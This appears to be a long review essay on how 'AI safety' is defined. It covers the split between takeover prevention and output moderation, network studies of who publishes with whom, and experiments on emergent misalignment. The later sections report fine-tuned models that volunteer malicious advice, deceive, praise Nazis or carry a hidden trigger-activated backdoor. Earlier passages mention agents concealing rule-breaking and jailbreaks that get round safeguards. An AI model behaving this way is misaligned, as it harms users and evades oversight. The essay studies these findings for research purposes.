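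Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate part of this worry. They reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it deserved to, though they suspect it wouldn't. Someone who thinks a takeover is likely would expect the opposite, and could accept the Safety Conception while spending all their money on preventing takeover. The argument gives a good reason not to set priorities by definition, since that rules projects out before anyone has compared them, but it doesn't establish which projects should come first.

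### Does "harm" cover everything that matters?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety covers every harm, but they argue that it still excludes some work on AI. Their examples include research on who may legitimately exercise power through AI and efforts to seek justice for people whom a system has already harmed. A woman whose loan application a program has rejected may also want an explanation to understand and challenge the decision, and that explanation may be worth having even if it never improves the program.

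The boundary is less clear than this list suggests. Early in their paper, Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that research on the private concentration of power clearly belongs to AI safety. Later they say that questions about power don't fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. Both statements could be true if AI safety covers the damage that concentrated power does but not the question of who should hold it. But this would divide research on fairness awkwardly. On their account, AI safety researchers largely assume that an outcome is harmful and that they can measure it. Measuring bias in lending software would then count as AI safety, but asking whether the measure captures fairness at all would often belong to another field. AI ethics would therefore keep a large subject of its own even under the broadest of the three definitions.

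Takeover prevention has the same difficulty. Suppose an AI system took permanent control of every government and kept people healthy, rich and reasonably content. This would be wrong largely because nobody had given it the right to rule and nobody could remove it. The Safety Conception does not cover this problem if harm means only injury or suffering. It does if losing self-government is itself a harm, but then AI safety has to address questions of power and legitimacy again. Harding and Kirk-Giannini discuss these questions mainly in connection with AI ethics, but the questions are just as important to people who worry about takeover.

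### Concept creep

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) measure how far the meaning of "safety" has stretched from a definition that safety engineers used long before chatbots existed. Under that definition, a system is safe if it doesn't cause unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health has traditionally meant death, injury and severe psychological damage. A car can be safe even though it might crash, if people have judged that risk acceptable. International standards for cars and industrial electronics rely on a similar idea.

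The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term *concept creep* in 2016 for the gradual expansion of ideas connected with harm. One of his examples is bullying, which in the 1970s meant intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a weaker one. The word later included milder acts, such as unrepeated or unintentional ones, which Haslam calls vertical creep. It also spread to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work or abusing somebody online, which he calls horizontal creep.

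Fearnley and Habli argue that the scope of safety has crept outward in two directions. Horizontally, it now includes systemic injustice, such as biased hiring and the erosion of democracy, and the existential risk from a superintelligence. Vertically, it now includes milder effects on users' moods and mental wellbeing. They cite research linking regular chatbot use, in some cases, to emotional distress and overdependence, and a proposal that safety tests should cover offensive language and sexual content because of their effects on users.

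Takeover prevention and output moderation are both later additions to this baseline. Takeover prevention is horizontal creep. Moderation of offensive text is mostly vertical creep, though the part that deals with stereotypes and propaganda is horizontal.

There are exceptions on both sides. If a chatbot helps somebody poison a neighbour, the harm is the kind that safety engineers have always counted. Human extinction is also a harm to health, but Fearnley and Habli treat existential risk as something new partly because it includes the loss of human agency and of people's capacity to create value, which no standard for industrial electronics has covered.

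The people who made "AI safety" the name of a field started with extinction rather than this baseline, and the term was later extended to rude chatbots. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a note that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety, as well as tracing a change over time. Their comparison is still useful because people on either side of the two-way split sometimes speak as if theirs were the proper meaning of "safety" and the other an intrusion, when neither has the better claim in the engineers' sense of the word.

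The expansion encourages developers to consider more kinds of harm and to specify which ones they mean. It has also provoked complaints. John Tasioulas, who directs an institute for AI ethics at Oxford, said the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI summit had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli warn that if everything is a safety issue, the word will be of no practical use, but they don't say whether the expansion is good or bad on the whole.

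In an earlier draft, *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) propose that safe AI should cover physical and psychological harm, and that systemic harms should belong to a broader category of "ethical AI". Their reason is that safety engineering methods can handle psychological harm, which they demonstrate with a bow-tie diagram for a chatbot that produces toxic text.

The toxic output goes in the middle of the diagram. Its causes, such as poor monitoring by the developer, go on the left. Measures that might prevent the output, such as more testing with hostile prompts, go between the causes and the output. The consequences, from minor distress to serious psychological damage, go on the right, with measures that might limit them, such as a cap on how much a person can use the chatbot. An engineer can then check whether each path through the diagram has an adequate barrier.

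Nobody could easily draw such a diagram for the decline of democracy, because systemic harms are slow and indirect, and depend on politics and culture as much as on the software. Fearnley and colleagues conclude that existing safety methods can't handle these harms. This is a reasonable point about methods, but it would seem to apply to much of takeover prevention too, since the path from a present model to a loss of human control is also long and speculative. Their boundary would include much of output moderation, the source of their worked example, but leave it unclear whether takeover falls inside.

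### Models, systems and intentions

Safety engineers also disagree with AI researchers about what can be safe. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to treating alignment as a form of safety. She argues that to an engineer, alignment is a system requirement, a statement of what somebody wants the system to do. Safety concerns the harm a system may do to others, including while it meets that requirement.

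In her example, one requirement for a self-driving car is that it should move into the correct lane before a turn. The corresponding safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user travelling at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement and still cause a crash.

Khlaaf's distinction applies well to misuse, where an obedient model is part of the danger. It is a weaker objection to takeover prevention, where the main fear is a system that pursues goals nobody intended, because Khlaaf herself counts failures to meet the intent among the things safety must address. But her argument means an aligned system would still need a separate assessment of the harm it might do.

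Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, go further and argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. In phishing, for example, a fraudster's email persuades someone to open a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. Because the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which never reaches the model, a developer would have to stop the model from writing any emails to prevent it from writing phishing emails.

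Their other examples are similar. A person developing a biological weapon would mostly ask general questions about biology. A propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences against misuse to be outside the model, as email scanners and lists of malicious sites are for phishing. They think the belief that safety is a property of models has persisted because it would be convenient if it were true. A company could then test its model, declare it safe and know roughly where its responsibility ended.

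Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to problems like bias and reward hacking. They accept that some content is bad in any context, such as sexual images of children. At first they also listed sexual images made without a person's consent, but they withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person consented.

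Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that developers should sometimes intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its surroundings, and that deciding which takes skill. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this, since they had already said that training and testing models was useful. The disagreement is therefore more about emphasis than the two titles suggest.

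Their example of biological weapons has weakened since 2024. They argued that information about pathogens was already on the internet and that the hard part was the laboratory work. Casper and Mindermann report that models now outperform experts with doctorates on some biological and chemical tests, so a model's abilities matter more than the essay suggested. But they also say that people can consistently get around models' safeguards, and they propose, among other measures, screening orders for synthetic DNA, which is a defence outside the model.

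Other researchers extend the argument from misuse to harm in general. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common measure of a program's accuracy, calls safety a property of complex "socio-technical systems", meaning people, institutions and their machines together. It argues that individuals will make bad decisions, but that these lead to accidents only when the structure around them allows it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, also assumes that harm arises jointly from a model, its users and the setting, so the incidents can illustrate this view but don't independently confirm it.

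The argument about context applies differently to takeover. A model that writes a phishing email lacks information that the fraudster has. When an agent breaks a rule and conceals it, the agent has information that its overseers lack. The tendency to conceal also stays with the model across deployments, so it makes sense to evaluate the model itself. The damage the agent can do still depends on its surroundings, including which accounts it can use and whether anyone can stop it.

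Takeover prevention therefore includes work on models, such as alignment training, and work on systems, such as monitoring agents and confining them to a closed environment. Output moderation includes both kinds of work too, since developers train models to refuse and also watch accounts for abuse. So the distinction between models and systems doesn't separate the two kinds of AI safety.

### A word that people share without agreeing on it

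All these writers except Fearnley and Habli, in their paper on concept creep, are trying to improve the definition. Wang suggests that the term may work because it lacks one. Wang describes AI safety as a *boundary object*, something that lets different communities cooperate around a loose common idea while each interprets it in its own way.

Wang contrasts the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which addresses discrimination, with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill mainly about models that might cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage. A model could satisfy either document and fail the other. Yet a 2023 presidential order grouped civil rights, job disruption and biological security under the heading of safe and trustworthy AI, and Wang thinks it reflects the influence of several communities with different ideas of safety.

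The Singapore agenda is a more recent example. Its contributors came from 13 countries and included people from AI companies, governments and universities. They agreed on research priorities that cover suicides involving chatbots, fake nude images, biological weapons and loss of control. The agenda's glossary defines alignment, control and superintelligence, but not safety. A precise definition might well have made agreement harder.

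Vagueness also causes problems. Wang points out that American controls on chip exports are mostly about competition with China, but can pass as safety measures once people describe AI development as a cold war. When everyone uses the same word, people can also overlook the question of whose safety is at stake. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, raised that question at the 2023 summit when she asked whether explicit deepfakes from an abusive partner were not "existential" for the woman they threatened.

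### Which disagreements are only verbal?

A simple way to test whether a dispute is only about a word is to give each side its own word and see whether they still want different things. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI" and prefers to focus on physical and psychological harm. But Habli says that discrimination and threats to democracy are serious whether or not they count as safety, and that safety engineers should take them into account where they are causally relevant. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would call work on discrimination AI safety. If both sides would support the same work, they disagree only about what to call it.

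Even a disagreement about words can have practical effects when a budget or a committee seat depends on the label. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the two groups of researchers to publish in the same places, and want companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Fearnley and Habli think some separation may help clarify who is responsible for what. They disagree about how to organise people, and new vocabulary wouldn't resolve that.

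Several other disputes would also remain. Harding and Kirk-Giannini doubt that work on catastrophes would rank above other work in a fair comparison, while many takeover researchers are convinced that it would. They disagree about probabilities and about which interventions succeed. Narayanan and Kapoor would put less effort into making models refuse and more into defences elsewhere, a dispute over where a given sum of money prevents the most harm. Habli wants the people a system affects to help decide which risks are acceptable, and a developer might prefer to decide alone.

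The two-way split raises both sorts of question. One is whether offensive output should count as a "safety" problem, which is largely a matter of wording. The other is whether training a model to refuse harmful requests also makes it less likely to deceive its operators, which depends on how models work and can't be settled by definition.

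## Do researchers form two communities?

If takeover prevention and output moderation were separate fields, mostly different people would probably work on them. Records of who has written papers with whom offer a partial test. Roytburg and Miller carried out the first large study of this kind and found a wide gap between AI safety and AI ethics. Whether that gap also separates takeover from output moderation depends on how they sorted the papers.

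### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, five language technology, and three ethics or trustworthy AI. Using surveys of the two fields, they drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and kept every paper that matched at least one. The keywords let in many irrelevant papers, with false-positive rates of 41% for the safety list and 56% for the ethics list on a trial set of 225 hand-labelled papers. They therefore had a language model read the titles and abstracts and discard papers whose main subject was something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

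Roytburg and Miller then gave each paper a score equal to the number of safety keywords divided by the number of keywords from both lists. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. A score of 1 makes a paper "pure" safety, a score of 0 makes it pure ethics, and anything in between is mixed. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers together. To see who worked with whom, they used co-authorship instead of citations, because people cite each other for many reasons, while writing a paper together takes collaboration.

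Their main measure is *homophily*, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. In a network, it is the share of links that join two members of the same group.

Among six hypothetical researchers, Ana, Ben and Carla work on safety, and Dev, Eve and Femi work on ethics. Each pair of safety researchers has written a paper together, which makes three links. Dev has written with Eve, and Eve with Femi, which adds two more. Carla has also written with Dev. Five of the six links are within a group, so homophily, the share of links within a group, is 83%. It is 75% (three of four) for links involving a safety researcher and 67% (two of three) for links involving an ethics researcher. Only 6 of the 15 possible pairs are within a group, so if the researchers had chosen co-authors at random, the expected homophily would be about 40%.

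The real network gives almost the same figures. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, Roytburg and Miller measured homophily of 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. Two groups of roughly equal size would produce about 50% by chance. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the overall figure rose to 90.7%.

Roytburg and Miller also asked how much the two groups depend on a few go-betweens. In the small example, every chain of co-authors from Ana to Femi runs through Carla and Dev. In the real network, the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers. (The abstract attributes a figure of over 85% to 5% of papers, but the results are about authors.) When they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the shortest chains between the relabelled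 groups. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a few very prolific people in the network, and it would exist without any divide between safety and ethics.

The figures on distance are more informative. Within five steps, a chain of co-authors connects 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random, so there is a gap between the groups. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected within five steps, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be that close to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Safety researchers are more tightly connected, at 23.6%. By seven steps, the difference between pairs within a group and pairs across groups is no longer statistically significant.

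### What the labels assume

A method with two lists of keywords places every paper on a scale between two ends, so it could not have found more than two communities. Someone who makes image classifiers more reliable and someone who writes about superintelligence would both score 1, even if they had never heard of each other. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that other categories might have given different results.

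In their own counts, only 9.5% of the papers are mixed, but 51% of the authors with two or more papers are. Part of this gap is mechanical, since one stray keyword makes an author mixed, and people who publish more have more chances to use one. Still, about half of these authors have used the vocabulary of both fields, which one wouldn't expect if they formed two closed camps.

A less obvious problem is that authors get their labels from their papers, and co-authors share a paper. Suppose the paper by Carla and Dev contains only ethics keywords. Carla now has an ethics paper, so she is no longer pure safety. If it contains only safety keywords, Dev is no longer pure ethics. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author therefore can't have written a paper together, and the links between groups in the 83.1% figure must involve mixed authors whom the calculation assigned to one side. Writing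 a paper together also pulls both authors' scores in the same direction, which raises homophily whatever their preferences. Comparing the result with shuffled labels doesn't correct for this, because shuffling breaks the connection between the labels and the papers.

The network of papers avoids this difficulty, because a paper's label depends only on its own words and two papers are linked if they share an author. Roytburg and Miller found homophily of 71.2% in this network, again compared with about 50% by chance. They attribute the lower figure to a few authors who publish on both sides. That may be right, but the way they labelled authors could also explain some of the difference. There seems to be some divide, since most researchers appear to stay with one vocabulary, but nearly three in ten links cross it.

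### Where research on chatbot output belongs

The division between safety and ethics also differs from the division between takeover and output moderation. Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords include "existential risk", "power-seeking" and "shutdown problem", but also "jailbreaking", "guardrails" and "safety filters". Their ethics keywords include "hate speech", "content moderation" and "misinformation". They would therefore group a paper on training a chatbot to refuse bomb-making requests with papers on superintelligence, and a paper on detecting racist posts with papers on biased hiring. In their instructions to the language model, they even used a method for making models generate less harmful content as an example of AI safety.

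Both groups include work on output moderation. If researchers who study takeover often co-author papers with those who study refusals, the calculation counts this as homophily within safety. A high homophily figure might therefore be evidence against the view that AI safety is two fields, but nobody can tell without dividing the safety group further.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences into four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, and general machine learning. Of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as ethics in their co-authorship study, 81.1% were also classed as ethics here. Of those they had labelled as safety, only 27.3% were still classed as safety, while 31.0% were classed as reliability and explanation and 32.1% as general machine learning. A large part of the "safety community" in the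 co-authorship study therefore seems to consist of people who make ordinary models more dependable and work on neither takeover nor moderation. Silva and Oduro's scheme isn't neutral either, because it deliberately uses the narrower definition of safety found in AI companies' policies on extreme risks, but a third group did appear once the labels allowed for one.

Even under this definition, the conferences publish very little directly about takeover. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro confirmed, only 28, or 1.3%, are on controlling untrusted models, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounts for 34.9%. Red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses, accounts for 19.3%, and alignment training for 18.2%. Red-teaming, alignment training, safeguards and evaluations of harmful behaviour together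 make up 47%, and much of this work concerns what a model will say.

These numbers probably understate research on takeover. Silva and Oduro give each paper one main topic, so a project that looks inside a model for signs of deception may count only as interpretability. They also left out workshops, preprints and company reports, where a lot of the work on takeover appears. Theoretical work on idealised agents, an old concern of takeover researchers, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, though the number of such papers rose from about 6 to 8. Its share fell because the total grew from 34 papers to 1,282, with red-teaming and alignment training growing alongside chatbots.

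Silva and Oduro also found research on the same moderation tools in two literatures. Several papers show that toxicity filters, hate-speech classifiers or alignment training harm minority users, especially speakers of African American English, but these papers present the harm as an ethics problem. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none mentions Black communities. This is partly a result of Silva and Oduro's classification rules, which put most work on social bias in language models in the ethics class. But a check that doesn't depend on the classes gives a similar result. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only 3 describe the racial harm in safety vocabulary.

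The two fields also use different evidence. About 10% of ethics papers draw on data from human participants, compared with 1% of safety papers. But most papers in both fields appeared at the big machine-learning and language conferences, including nearly all the safety papers and 65.8% of the ethics papers.

### Other maps of the field

One way to avoid assuming two groups is to collect papers on AI safety and see which words occur together. *AI Safety for Everyone* did this with 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. The search covered two large databases and combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". A mapping program then found four clusters of terms:

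- human and social concerns, such as trust, accountability and safety assurance;
- safe reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error under constraints;
- supervised learning, mostly classifiers that have to cope with noisy data;
- adversarial attacks and defences, such as images altered to fool a classifier.

A separate reading of the papers produced eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, such as when a model misclassifies a corrupted image. It was followed by lack of monitoring, misspecified systems, lack of control enforcement, unsafe exploration, adversarial attacks and changing data. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes the papers on superintelligence and how to contain it. Neither takeover nor output moderation has its own cluster.

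The choice of sources explains a good deal of this. The search word "robust" was bound to bring in papers about noise. *AI Safety for Everyone* also excluded most preprints and the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where takeover researchers publish much of their work, although it recovered some of them by following citations from 11 influential papers. The search closed on 1 November 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, when few papers on output moderation could have passed peer review. The review therefore undercounts research on both takeover and output moderation. It is good evidence that a large engineering literature called "safety" belongs to neither group, but poor evidence of that literature's relative size. Clusters of words also don't necessarily correspond to communities of researchers.

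Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) later filled one of these gaps in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* by adding preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, for a total of 1,780 safety papers. They compared these with 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both. On this measure, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

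This number is striking, but most specialised papers in any science ignore neighbouring specialities. Readers wouldn't expect an article on appeals against loan decisions to discuss superintelligence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the fields share many problems, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, jailbreaks and how a machine could learn human values. Other topics appeared almost entirely in one field, such as facial recognition in ethics and, in safety, attackers who tamper with an agent's reward signals from outside. They admit they assumed a binary distinction to keep the data manageable. They left out "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into safety research and would have blurred the line most.

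By their count, only 32 papers attacked the other field's whole approach, and ethics papers did so more than four times as often as safety papers. The two fields mostly ignore each other in print, though Scott Aaronson's remark about "two communities that despise each other" may describe social media.

According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), people sometimes treat alignment as a third camp beside safety and ethics, and sometimes as part of one or the other.

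### What researchers say about themselves

Surveys can reach people whose work never appears at a conference. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 of them. Respondents chose one of four primary areas: technical (32 people), sociotechnical (26), governance (25) and normative, which includes moral philosophy (10). The technical researchers tended to place less value on research with human subjects, such as interviews and experiments, and worked with other disciplines less often.

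The four groups in Bo and colleagues' survey divide researchers by training and method. Programmers who measure bias and programmers who test for deception could both belong to the technical group, while a lawyer interested in either problem would belong to governance. But the count of four came from the questionnaire, just as the count of two came from the keyword lists. Bo and colleagues also recruited mainly through a conference for safety and ethics researchers, so their respondents are probably more willing than most to work across fields.

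Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did find two groups of opinions on a different question. Field asked 111 AI experts whether they agreed with statements like "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". People who agreed with this statement also tended to think that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. The opposing "uncontrollable agent" view is that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

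The disagreement is about whether takeover is a realistic danger, and somebody on either side could work on output moderation. The two views also overlap. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The correlations that define the two views go as low as 0.25, which means that one answer can account for only about 6% of the variation in another.

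Field also found that 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on, and it is central to many arguments about takeover. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field suggests that better explanations might change their minds, but people who find a subject unconvincing may also not bother to read about it. The sample represents safety researchers poorly, since they made up only about 9% of it and came mostly from a single fellowship. Only a tenth of the people Field contacted responded.

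### Divisions among people who fear a takeover

The people most worried about existential risk also disagree with one another. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. All at least partly accepted that AI could be an existential risk. Seven accepted, to some degree, the usual story in which an AI system with the wrong goals seizes control, and two explicitly rejected it.

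Alex Turner, one of the two, said that language models had turned out to understand what people want well, and that an AI would take over only because a person had told it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1%. She worried more that AI would make inequality extreme and permanent, and put the chance of that at about 5%. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems that couldn't follow social and legal rules would destroy people's trust in institutions like banks and courts, until the economy collapsed. Some of these fears are about who holds power and whether institutions work, both familiar subjects in AI ethics.

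The experts disagreed about remedies too. Six favoured research into the inner workings of models, though two others were negative about it. Nine thought the field had relied too much on abstract arguments. Evan Hubinger defended the older theoretical work, saying there had been no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. Concern about AI safety had helped to bring about OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and five experts thought the existence of these companies was probably bad. Three wanted to slow AI development, while three thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake. Belrose argued that a pause would force alignment researchers to test their ideas on weak models and would drive other research underground.

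Eight of the 17 interviewees called the field too insular, and two of those eight criticised its treatment of AI ethics. Adam Gleave, one of the 17, told McLean that preventing a language model from saying toxic things is "a great benchmark" for aligning it. So although Gleave took the threat of takeover seriously, he did not defend a strict division between takeover prevention and output moderation.

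These interviews are now a historical record. McLean counted the people who raised a point, so the rest didn't necessarily disagree. Nobody from MIRI took part, although McLean approached several people there. MIRI's researchers were among the most convinced that AI would take over, so the interviews probably understate both the support for that view and the distance between the extremes.

Since then, the sharpest disagreement has been over whether anyone should build superintelligence. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined many of their critics in signing a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A second statement in 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, and none of the heads of the leading American AI companies signed it.

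One side of this quarrel thinks that competition between companies, and with China, makes superintelligence more or less inevitable, so the most careful developers should get there first. The other side thinks that nobody knows how to control such a system, so a race to build it could kill everyone whoever wins. This second group tends to want binding safety standards like those for medicines and aircraft, while the first is more inclined to trust voluntary commitments. Opponents of a ban on superintelligence reply that the term has no agreed definition and that a ban would encourage governments and companies to work in secret. Some people reject the choice between the two sides. They would like an international agreement to slow down, but don't think a relatively responsible company should stop by itself, and they want safety research to continue in case the agreement never comes.

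Supporters of a ban and safety-minded companies both say they want to prevent a takeover, but some of those supporters see the companies as a cause of the danger. On binding law, these critics may have more in common with an AI ethicist than with an alignment researcher at one of the companies. A study that sorted papers by keyword would still group them with the alignment researcher.

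## Do the two problems come apart inside a model?

One way to test whether the two problems are separate is to train a model to behave differently on one and see whether its behavior on the other changes. This is a more direct test than looking at how researchers group themselves, because those groupings don't change how a language model works.

If there is only one problem, the two kinds of behaviour should change together, but if there are two, a model should be able to pass the tests for one and fail the tests for the other. The best evidence for two problems would be some models failing only the first set of tests and others failing only the second, which neurologists call a double dissociation. For example, if one patient can speak but not understand speech, and another can understand but not speak, the two abilities probably depend on partly different things in the brain. The first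 patient alone would be weaker evidence, since understanding might simply be the harder task.

Researchers can't run a takeover in a laboratory, so they measure stand-ins such as malicious remarks about humanity, deception and interference with safety checks. Some of these are much closer to takeover than others.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Much of this research follows from one surprising experiment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for ordinary programming help, and the answer was code with a security hole and no comment or warning. For example, one user asked for a function that copies a file, and the code copied it but also gave everyone on the computer permission to alter the copy.

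The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The researchers also asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They sampled many answers to each question, used GPT-4o to score them for harm from 0 to 100, and discarded the incoherent ones. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The misaligned answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, a suggestion that a user fed up with their husband hire a hitman, and advice to a bored user to look for expired medicines. The more capable GPT-4.1, fine-tuned the same way, gave misaligned answers about half the time. Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*.

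In control experiments, training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for a computer security class. The answers in the two insecure datasets were identical, so the code alone can't explain the result. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the apparent intent behind its training examples. Hiding a security hole in a user's program seems malicious, but providing insecure code to a teacher who asked for it doesn't.

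In the *Peer Review File*, a referee for *Nature*, which published the research, objected that this treats the model too much like a person. The referee thought the classroom request might simply provide a strong, harmless context that overrides the effect of the code, which would also explain the control result.

Code isn't essential either. Betley and colleagues told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue nearly 15,000 sequences of numbers. They then deleted the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the sequences, which often contained numbers with bad associations, like 666 and 911. The trained model also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the questions were formatted like the training data.

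### Complying with harm and volunteering it

As another control, Betley and colleagues trained a "jailbroken" model to comply with harmful requests. It did so, but it didn't show the same broad malice as the insecure-code model, which gave malicious answers to harmless questions. Since the insecure-code model usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, the two failures are close to a double dissociation.

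The referee wasn't convinced that the result was new. A 2024 study led by Andy Arditi had found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's internal activity, a pattern that researchers can strengthen or remove. If so, the referee argued, training on one subject could be expected to make a model lose its refusals on others. Betley and colleagues replied that their model had mostly kept its refusals, and that there is "a fundamental difference" between risks from misuse and risks from misalignment. Their reply seems right about the experiment, because under the referee's explanation the insecure-code model should have complied with harmful requests, and it usually didn't.

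Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also found this pattern while looking for weaknesses in this research. In *An Emergent Mirage*, they trained an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, on risky financial advice. It began giving misaligned answers to harmless questions, but a standard test of responses to harmful requests showed no strong change.

The separation isn't complete, though. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) tested a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request, including requests for cruel insults and instructions for self-harm. On 44 questions like those Betley and colleagues used, but with a stricter grader, 7% of its answers were misaligned. In about half of these, the model recommended suicide to a user who had asked a harmless question about a problem in their life. Most of the rest were insults or reckless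 instructions that nobody had requested. Wang and colleagues think this probably came from the training to comply. So training a model to give harmful answers on request can also lead it to give them unprompted, although here it did so only in a few areas.

### Is this about takeover?

Betley and colleagues' experiments separate misuse from misalignment more clearly than they separate output moderation from takeover prevention. They sort harmful answers by whether the user asked for harm, but output moderation covers some answers of both kinds. A company would want to block advice about hiring a hitman whether or not the user asked for harm, and a filter could catch it in either case. Praise for Nazis, which the insecure-code model also produced, is a standard concern of output moderation.

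A model can say AI should rule the world without trying to rule it. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal. A takeover would presumably require a system to pursue an aim over many steps, and a chatbot that recommends a hitman in one answer and expired medicine in the next shows no sign of doing so. They also acknowledge that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could cause in practice.

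Some of their other results are closer to the concerns of people who fear a takeover. The insecure-code models were more likely to deceive, and differed markedly from the controls on a test of ethical violations in social situations. The researchers also trained a model to misbehave only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word. A developer who didn't know the trigger might test this model thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

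The other referee complained that Betley and colleagues had used "safety" too broadly. They had written that a few hostile training examples can compromise a model's safety, meaning its refusals, but emergent misalignment compromises safety too. The researchers dropped the phrase and argued hard that misuse and misalignment are different, though they still described both as safety concerns.

This referee also noticed that the misaligned answers closely resembled Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025, and wondered whether emergent misalignment had now happened outside a laboratory. That is only a guess, since the resemblance doesn't establish a common cause.

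### Learned villains

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o. A model's activity at any moment is a long list of numbers that means little to people, so the team used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few "features" from a set of 2.1 million. People can often guess what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most.

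Wang and colleagues measured each feature's activity before and after they fine-tuned the model on bad advice, and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had grown most. They then strengthened these features in the original model, a technique called *steering*, to see which ones produced misaligned answers. Finally, they weakened the most effective features in the misaligned models to see whether the answers improved. Ten features produced misaligned answers when strengthened and improved the misaligned models' answers when weakened.

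They named the strongest one the "toxic persona". The texts that activated it most were quotations from morally questionable characters, such as wartime pilots joking about the houses they had attacked. Several others related to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters in its first round of training, because the text it reads contains villains and satirists as well as helpful people. Fine-tuning then rewards some narrow kind of bad answer, such as wrong advice about car maintenance, and strengthens a character who would give such advice, because this makes the rewarded answers more likely. In their account, the same character also has opinions about humanity and ideas for making money quickly, which now appear in other conversations. In a related experiment, models rewarded for bad answers sometimes referred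 to a "bad boy persona" or something similar in their written reasoning.

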